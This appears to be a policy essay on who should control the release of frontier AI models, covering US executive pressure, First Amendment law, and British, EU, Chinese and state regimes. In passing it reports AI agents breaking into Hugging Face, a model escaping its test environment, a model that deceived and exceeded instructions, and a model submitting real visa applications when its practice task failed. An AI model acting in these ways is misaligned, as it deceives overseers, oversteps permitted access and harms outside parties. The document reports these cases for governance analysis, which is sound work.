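OpenAI did not want the limited preview to become the default, because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer systems. The company objected to case-by-case decisions and wanted a "repeatable process" for future models, which could still include government testing under settled rules.

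Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, went much further. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, he wrote that the order had created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". He argued that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reports that OpenAI had hired Ball as its head of strategic futures, which is a possible conflict of interest. SmarterX notes that he described the essay as his own view, not the company's.

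Ball blames the executive order too much. Lutnick acted against Anthropic under export law, and officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before they had finished the order's framework. But the legal basis may not matter much to a developer. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argues that a promise not to require approval "means nothing" if officials can severely restrict an unapproved model after launch. In July, Fortune (2026) similarly described "essentially a licensing regime" that the government denied existed.

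His complaint about the missing requirements is stronger. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a published standard to meet in June, and the August framework stayed secret. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but told Axios that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected to the lack of legal control over the GPT-5.6 preview: "No law. No process. No oversight."

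Defenders of early consultation can reply that it gives companies more clarity. A developer that talks to officials during testing can learn what worries them before it promises customers a launch date. The Congressional Research Service expects participants in the framework to work more closely with defence and civilian agencies, though participants may also face more probing questions about training data and safety tests.

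Consultation may also give developers some legal protection. If a criminal later misuses a model, its developer can show that it sought expert advice and acted on it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that a 2015 law on sharing cyber security information may protect some exchanges from antitrust and liability claims. It also expects that if most companies join a voluntary framework, its terms could become the standard of care for judging companies. That would help participants and put pressure on companies that stay out. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, asks whether officials might use the review period to extract concessions from developers.

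None of this protects a developer from the government. Anthropic had let officials test Fable 5's safeguards and told them the launch date, but still received the export-control order. OpenAI fared better after accepting the preview, but two cases are too few to show that cooperation made the difference, particularly because only Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the administration.

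### The law on informal pressure

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from suppressing speech, and officials cannot avoid that limit by using threats instead of orders. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan*. A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the listed books.

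According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, Rhode Island argued that the commission could impose only "informal sanctions". The Court ruled 8–1 against the state. It found that the distributor had not complied voluntarily and that the commission had in effect created a system of prior restraint, in which officials stop publication before any court has found it unlawful. The Court considered this more dangerous than criminal law in one respect, because the commission, unlike a prosecutor, did not have to prove a case at trial.

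The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo*. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. According to the complaint, she told the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its legal violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) unanimously allowed the case to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

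Officials may still argue for their views and try to persuade a company. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) distinguishes attempts to "convince" from attempts to "coerce". To tell them apart, courts consider the official's power, what the official said and how the recipient reacted. They ask whether a reasonable person would have understood the message as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech.

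### Whether the law covers access to a model

Lutnick had power over exports and had used it against Anthropic less than two weeks before he spoke to Altman. If he also warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 without approval, a court could well find that a reasonable executive would have taken it as a threat. OpenAI complied with an arrangement it openly disliked. This is a respectable case that OpenAI was coerced, although it depends heavily on anonymous accounts of one telephone call.

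A court would also have to decide whether limiting access to a model suppresses speech. The digital rights group EFF argues that it can. Its challenge to export controls on encryption software in the 1990s helped establish that computer code is a form of speech. People also use AI models to obtain information and express themselves. Officials would answer that they were restricting a tool for breaking into computers. The government can more easily justify a rule about what software does than one about the ideas it expresses.

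The government's purpose is probably the largest obstacle to applying the earlier cases. The officials in those cases objected to certain books and, allegedly, to the NRA's advocacy. Nobody has shown that the White House limited GPT-5.6 because it disliked OpenAI's statements or its model's output. *Vullo* would apply much more directly if officials delayed a model until the developer changed the model's answers about politics.

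Anthropic has better evidence of hostility to its views, but courts have disagreed about what that evidence proves. In August Lin ruled that the bans and one of the supply-chain designations were unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. A Defense Department memorandum had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. Lin relied on *Vullo* to reject the government's argument that a contract dispute could not involve protected speech. She did not rule on the June export controls.

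In September the appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the law covered what Anthropic did, whatever its motives. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law for deliberate, deceptive sabotage. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling could turn procurement law into a means of coercing companies that openly insist on contract terms. The decision came too late to influence the June releases, but it strengthens the government's position in later negotiations.

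Legal scholars do not seem to have published an analysis applying *Bantam Books* or *Vullo* to the GPT-5.6 request or the June order. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay both examined the order mainly through export law. The closest discussion is Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, in which two First Amendment experts considered *Vullo* in a dispute about what chatbots say. According to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Ball has said that the most important legal questions in AI now all concern the First Amendment.

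The question may not reach a court soon. OpenAI got its wide release after 13 days, which left it little reason to sue officials whose goodwill it might need for the next model. A customer excluded from the preview would have more reason to sue, but would first have to prove that the government was responsible for the exclusion.

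## Britain, the European Union, China and US states

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) until American agencies had tested them. AISI could not insist on earlier access, because it can test models only if their developers agree. The EU, China and two large US states have laws that affect the release of models, but the laws apply at different points and give officials very different powers.

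| Authority | When it sees a model | Power to block or recall | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AISI | Before release, if the developer agrees | None | Whatever AISI decides to publish |
| EU: the Commission's AI Office | Receives a report around launch; can demand access for an evaluation | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Summaries of developers' reports, in some cases |
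| China: Cyberspace Administration | Before a service opens to the Chinese public | Can refuse registration or suspend a service | A list of registered services |
| California and New York | No right to see it before release | None before release; can sue afterwards | Developers' safety plans and reports on new models |

### Britain

AISI was set up in 2023 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it began working with Microsoft on tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards. If AISI finds a serious danger, it can warn the developer, tell ministers or publish the result, but it cannot stop the model's release.

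The arrangement first failed with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September for approved partners only. Anthropic had not given AISI the model beforehand, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had tested Anthropic's earlier models before their release. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, but the Cabinet Office said publicly that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

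A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported the White House request. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which had also helped make the GPT-5.6 request in June. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. "This has been our policy with every new frontier model", the official said.

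That remark is hard to check. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which fits the policy only if American agencies had tested it first. They may have, since the US government was among the model's earliest users. AISI and the US government both tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch, but Anthropic did not say which tested them first.

It is also unclear whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far, and the company declined to comment. In its launch announcement, Anthropic had limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and mentioned talks with the government about adding partners at home and abroad. AISI may therefore have lost access under a wider restriction on foreigners. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts a second refusal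 by Anthropic within the month. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company confirmed which of these models AISI had missed.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) says developers could again give AISI early access without offending the White House. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the change. Butcher calls the original request an order, but nobody has identified a legal power behind it.

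AISI has had early access since then, though another telephone call from Washington could end it again. It tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI said that AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before launch. Both models came out in November. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 December, also drew on AISI's pre-deployment tests of frontier models.

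The US has some reason to want access to models first, since officials can use the time to repair their own networks. But AISI is a small group of government specialists, and keeping a model from them closes only one of many ways it could leak. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies' own security would not prevent an adversarial country from stealing their models. If he is right, the larger risk is theft from the developers.

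Delaying AISI also hurts the public, including Americans. CAISI stopped publishing its findings in June, so AISI's reports are now the main public source of government test results on American models. In July the two bodies jointly assessed China's Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. The result appeared on AISI's website.

British ministers have not asked Parliament to give AISI a right to test models. Narayan planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the duty of critical infrastructure companies to report AI-related security breaches. Ministers would then hear sooner about an attack on a power company, but AISI would still need the developer's permission to examine the model involved. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek common international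 safety standards.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk above a certain amount of training compute. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their training runs in advance, so this notice can arrive months before launch. The Commission then knows that a model exists or soon will, but the notice does not give officials access to the model.

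Article 55 also requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply even if the developer makes the weights public. The American framework of August 2026, by contrast, reportedly excludes open-weight models.

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

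Under that chapter, a developer must do the following before putting a model on the EU market:

1. assess at least four risks, namely help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber abilities, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation;
2. compare the results with limits it has set in advance, and go ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable;
3. in most cases, have independent outside evaluators test the model;
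4. write all this up in a report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 working days later. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days, so a model could go from its first partners to the general public before the AI Office had read the full report.

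The Code also lists staged release as one way to reduce risk, but the developer decides whether to use it and how long each stage lasts. The AI Office does not approve partners or launch dates.

The Commission's power comes later. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and demand access to it, including its source code, if the developer's documents are not enough or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. Article 93 lets it request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, whereas OpenAI had no comparable way to challenge the GPT-5.6 request.

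Developers' duties under the EU AI Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The duties therefore applied when Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview and Fable 5 in the first half of 2026, but the AI Office could not yet fine anyone for breaking them. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Whether the Act applies to a partner-only release may also depend on where the partners are. A model is on the EU market once a developer supplies it there in the course of business, even for free. If Anthropic lets a French power company use a Mythos model to search its own software, that probably counts. If every partner is American, European officials have a much weaker claim to see the model, although attackers may one day use a similar one against European networks. In that case, European bodies that want early access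 have to ask for it, much as AISI does.

### China

China requires approval before launch, but mainly for services that the Chinese public will use. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators interpret that condition broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. The company applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, and the national office also reviews the application. A company that only builds an app on a model someone else has already registered follows a simpler procedure.

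The company submits its own assessment along with its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials then put batches of their own questions to the model, many of them about politics and President Xi Jinping, the Financial Times reported in July 2024. An employee of one company said the company had failed the first time for no clear reason and had needed months to pass.

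A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks that the company has to test for, in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions on these risks, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse, of which the model must refuse at least 95%, and another 500 to check that the model does not refuse questions it should answer.

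These tests mainly check content. A censor may accept a 95% refusal rate, because other filters and account rules catch some of what the model fails to refuse, but that rate is poor protection against a persistent attacker. A list of forbidden questions also would not show whether a model can take over a network by itself.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee updated in September 2025, also discusses cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. But it is guidance, and developers do not have to pass a test based on it before launching a model.

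The rules also have a gap for open-weight models, because they do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering a service to the public in China. A developer that uploads weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, can argue that it is publishing a file and not running a service. A Chinese company that later builds a chatbot on those weights would have to register it, but a user outside China can run the model without any contact with the regulator.

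A regulator that wanted to make open weights safer would have to act before the weights are released, for example by requiring developers to remove dangerous material from the training data. AISI tested this method on open-weight biology models in October and found it effective and selective, but further training might undo it.

Within China, the Cyberspace Administration can withhold registration, order a company to correct its model, and suspend a service that breaks the rules. It publishes a list of registered services but not their test results, so a foreign government learns from the list only that a service has passed.

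### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of frontier models since 1 January 2026, with heavier duties for those earning more than $500 million a year. These large developers must publish a plan explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving, for example, weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control.

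The developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it releases the model. A large developer must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety or national security. California officials don't get a copy of the model and can't hold it back, so in effect they read the report when the public does.

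California's law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A launch limited to partners who use the model to repair software therefore probably counts. California would then get its report at the first stage of a staged release, when there is still time to discuss the next stage. This is an advantage over a rule tied to general release, because a model such as Mythos Preview may never be released generally.

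The state receives some information in private. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

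New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and made the law resemble SB 53. The final law gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to models released in 2026.

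The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with burdensome ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains binding unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. On 9 October Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. SB 53 has a similar requirement.

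California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

SB 53's incident rules probably did not cover the break-in. Most of the law's categories of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The closest of the others covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this includes agents that hacked an outside company during a test of hacking. A negligence lawsuit would not depend on these categories, and it could lead developers to protect outsiders during internal tests as well. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and a court may take years to decide what OpenAI should have done.

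### A month's ban and a hospital's software

Suppose the US government bars foreigners for 30 days from using a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws. Hospitals in Los Angeles, Leeds, Lyon and Chengdu all run the same patient-records program, which contains a serious flaw. The harm the ban does abroad depends largely on who makes the program. Assume the maker finds the flaw as soon as it gets the model and takes 14 days to write a patch, which the median hospital takes another 87 days to install. Those figures are the average patching time and median installation time reported earlier in 2026.

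| Maker | Gets the model | Patch ready | Median hospital has installed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | Day 0 | Day 14 | Day 101 |
| Foreign | Day 30 | Day 44 | Day 131 |

If the software's maker is American, the ban does not delay the patch for anyone, and hospitals abroad need the patch much more than the model. But attackers often strike within days of a flaw's publication. A hospital in Leeds learns of the flaw on the same day as the attackers, while one in Los Angeles may have had a private warning through the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. If the maker is foreign, every hospital waits an extra month for the patch, including the American ones the ban was supposed to protect.

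The US government could fix most of this without lifting the ban. It could exempt makers of essential software wherever they are based, as Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations in June. It could also warn foreign cyber security agencies before a patch comes out, as it did in December when it briefed Britain on the weaknesses in cryptography. American export rules on hacking tools already make an exception for information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability. Officials would need to confirm that an emergency order on a model keeps this exception.

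Britain could ask for access for AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which could search the program on the hospitals' behalf. A request succeeded in the autumn, but the reversal came 17 days after Politico revealed the request, and 17 days is more than half the length of this ban. Meanwhile, the NCSC could tell hospitals to disconnect the program from the internet where they can, and British researchers could search it with models still on sale, as Anthropic's older models were in June.

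The EU's strongest powers would be of little use to the hospital in Lyon. The Commission can order a developer to take a model off the European market, but it cannot make an American company supply one that Washington has barred. The EU's rules for software makers are more helpful. Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required them to warn European authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, although this means the warning comes only after attacks have begun. The duty covers much ordinary software sold in the EU, including American products, but certified medical devices fall under separate rules.

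China could use its own models to search the program. Kimi K3 was weaker than the best American models in the joint British and American assessment, but a weaker model may still find this flaw. Under Chinese rules from 2021, a maker that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid researchers from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. So Leeds and Lyon would have to wait for the maker's patch, and the Chinese government could know about the flaw before they did.

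Hospitals elsewhere could also download a Chinese open-weight model and do the search themselves, but attackers could do the same. AISI cautioned in July that the lag it had measured does not predict when such models will match the latest jump in cyber ability.

California cannot lift a federal export order, and SB 53 does not let the state decide who may use a model. But California's public university runs several large hospitals, whose American staff would keep access to the model during the ban. They could use it to search the program and report the flaw to the program's maker, whose patch would then also be available in Leeds.

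## Who should set the conditions of release

Britain's testers can only advise on a release, the European Commission can recall a model, and Chinese regulators can refuse to register a service. The United States has not settled whether the final decision should belong to the developer, the executive branch deciding case by case, or a regulator acting under a statute. Congress could also leave the decision with developers but make them answer to independent assessors and the courts. The choice matters most when a developer and officials disagree, as Anthropic and the Commerce Department did in June 2026.

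### The developer

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that in the company's own tests the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that it had also become more persistent. Persistence helps an agent finish long tasks, but it also makes the agent more likely to try a forbidden route when the permitted one fails.

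There is no sign that any official asked OpenAI to hold the model back. The government's cyber benchmark would not have revealed the problem, because it measures hacking skill, not obedience.

The case for leaving release decisions to developers has three premises:

1. The developer knows the model best and sees its faults first.
2. It can act at once, without a hearing or a letter from Washington.
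3. It has enough to lose from a bad release to act on what it knows.

OpenAI's decision is good evidence for the first two premises but weaker evidence for the third, because OpenAI gave up little by waiting. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and two smaller models had followed it the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI was also short of computing power. Earlier in September it had temporarily stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company that can barely serve its existing customers loses less by postponing a new product. Customers waited only until November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

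OpenAI had been less careful a few months earlier. The New York Times reported that the company ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that executives pushed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). OpenAI's decision in September therefore shows that a company can hold back a model, but it does not show that a company with no other products and a rival about to launch would do so.

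A simple example shows how much can depend on the rival. Suppose that two companies each have a model that failed the company's own safety tests. Launching it carries an expected loss of 5, in any unit, from accidents and lost trust. Holding it back costs 3 if the rival also holds back, but 8 if the rival launches and takes customers. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the average cost of holding back is

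3p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 5p

This is less than 5 only if p is above 0.6. So a company that would gladly wait if its rival also waited will launch if it thinks the rival is as likely to launch as to wait.

OpenAI has made a similar argument. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment. In September Sam Altman discussed a joint pause with rival developers at a staff meeting, though agreement looked difficult. By December the company was proposing shared limits that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted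 summary of the proposal.

David Sacks told executives who wanted a slowdown to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", as quoted in NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). He is right that no law forces a company to launch a model, but a company that waits while its competitors launch is still at a disadvantage.

A model that is not launched also remains inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were never publicly released. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Such disclosures would give officials some information about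 internal use, which a rule about public launches does not cover.

### The executive branch, case by case

Supporters of executive control argue that the president's officials should set release conditions one model at a time. These officials can act as quickly as a developer and have no product to sell. They may also know things a developer doesn't, because they have intelligence about foreign hackers and about weaknesses in the government's own networks. They can respond to a particular model that suddenly shows a dangerous ability, even if Congress did not foresee it.

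The June order shows that officials can act quickly. They published none of their evidence, so it is harder to tell whether secret intelligence improved the decision.

The same freedom allows officials to be arbitrary, because an official who decides case by case doesn't have to treat similar models alike. A company that fears this may spend its effort on pleasing officials instead of improving its safeguards, even if nobody has received a favour. The June order invited suspicion because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market" to Ground Level AI, and Axios quoted the remark that month.

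Defenders of executive control can answer that one coordinating body would make decisions more consistent. Trump created a candidate for that role in October.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael of the Defense Department. The vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and Sacks are also members, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

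The members are as divided as officials were over Executive Order 14409. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bessent still favours some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worry that regulation would slow development or reduce competition. By October, officials had used the voluntary reviews for top models from Google as well as Anthropic and OpenAI.

*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. This gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also asked the president's science advisers to study three subjects: cyber security and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White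 House account that the members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts an incident unrelated to a model launch. Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

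The task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", but they cited no law requiring this and named no penalty. Michael is designing a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and safeguard bypasses. The day after the meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents.

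A demand without a penalty could still work while the White House has everyone's attention. However, Anthropic came forward voluntarily and then became the subject of a public warning, which may make the next company hesitate. For this reason, aviation regulators often protect people who promptly report their own mistakes. Michael's system would probably receive more reports if it offered similar protection, at least for incidents that caused no harm.

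On 3 December the task force agreed on dates with the six companies that had signed the September accord. Besides hiring an outside auditor, each company is to form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The controls therefore address the kind of disobedience that the government's cyber benchmark does not measure. The companies need only "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

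In October, *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) described the task force as focusing on how to use existing law to make companies behave responsibly. By 6 December, the task force had not publicly set release conditions for any model. So far it has coordinated officials without limiting their discretion, and companies still have no published standard they could hold those officials to.

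### A regulator acting under a statute

Congress could replace this discretion with a regulator that has to follow a written law. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model can seriously harm people who never agreed to the risk.
2. Its developer gains too much from launching to be the only judge of that risk.
3. Officials without written rules can too easily favour or punish a company.
4. A statute can give someone else the power to stop a launch while fixing the criteria, the deadlines and a right of appeal.

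Anthropic has called for a transparent process of this kind, with the power to block unsafe deployments. The company would be subject to the process but would also benefit from it. Clear rules would protect it from another order like the one in June, and a large company can handle the paperwork more easily than a small rival.

The best-known bill in this area is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request, including code, training data and model weights. Anyone who deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

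The bill would ban developers from deploying a model if they refused to cooperate with the tests, but it would not create a full approval system, because it sets no score that a model has to reach. A developer could cooperate fully, get an alarming result and still launch. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could propose a power to block models. The bill would still go well beyond the voluntary agreements, because developers could no longer opt out of testing.

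Congress had passed no law broadly regulating AI by early October 2026, according to NPR. Trump opposes such legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Kupor thinks a statute would go out of date almost immediately. He told Curi that the worst mistake would be to regulate on the basis of "a static set of knowledge". The tests described earlier partly support him, since AISI meant its hardest cyber range to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it on the first attempt. But Congress doesn't have to write the tests into the law. It can set the procedure, let the regulator update the tests, and let a developer launch if the regulator misses its deadline.

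Developers might also train models to do well on the regulator's tests without making them safer. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, raised this possibility with Axios. Keeping the questions secret would help, as long as the regulator published what it was testing for and how it reached its decisions.

### The comparison with new drugs

Supporters of licensing often cite the approval of new drugs. An American company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has concluded, usually from controlled trials, that it is safe and effective for a stated use. The company has to produce the evidence. The FDA can also approve a risky drug on condition that only certified clinics or pharmacies supply it, much as a developer can limit a powerful model to trusted partners.

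Drug law also handles emergencies better than the Commerce Department did in June, because it lets officials act immediately while keeping their decisions subject to review. The FDA normally must offer a company a hearing before withdrawing an approval. If a drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, the health secretary can suspend the approval at once, but must then give the company a prompt hearing. The company can challenge a final withdrawal in a federal appeals court.

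The comparison with drugs fails because trials are much better at predicting side effects than attacks. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them suffers a certain side effect, the true rate is probably below about one in 1,000. (Statisticians get this limit, at 95% confidence, by dividing three by the number of patients.) The calculation works because future patients will resemble those in the trial and nobody is trying to cause the side effect. Three thousand harmless conversations with an AI model provide very little evidence about the danger from attackers, who search for the one input that defeats a safeguard and can share it with thousands of others the next day.

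AI models are also less stable than drugs, because a model can gain abilities after approval when someone connects it to better tools. A regulator would have to decide which changes need a new review. If every change needed one, developers would put off changes, including improvements to their safeguards.

Timing is another difficulty. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application, or six months for priority cases. AISI estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, so a model under review for ten months could reach the market after an equivalent that anyone can download for free. The government can seize unapproved pills at the border, but it has no comparable way to keep out a file that people can copy. An AI law would need to borrow drug law's burden of proof and right to a hearing, but set much shorter deadlines.

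### Independent assessment and liability

A developer could also keep the final decision on release but have to justify it to others. Outside assessors would examine the model and its safeguards, and people harmed by a careless release could sue. Supporters argue that the developer has the best information, that assessors can expose wishful thinking, and that the prospect of damages gives the developer a financial reason to invest in safety. No official would have to predict whether a model is safe, and companies could launch without permission.

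The September accord provides a weak version of the assessment. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Kupor and other officials told Curi that audits and reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law. Directors who learn from an auditor that the controls are failing take a legal risk if the company then tells investors that all is well. That risk could deter a company with public shareholders. But securities law compensates investors, so a hospital that loses its systems in an attack would need a different kind of claim.

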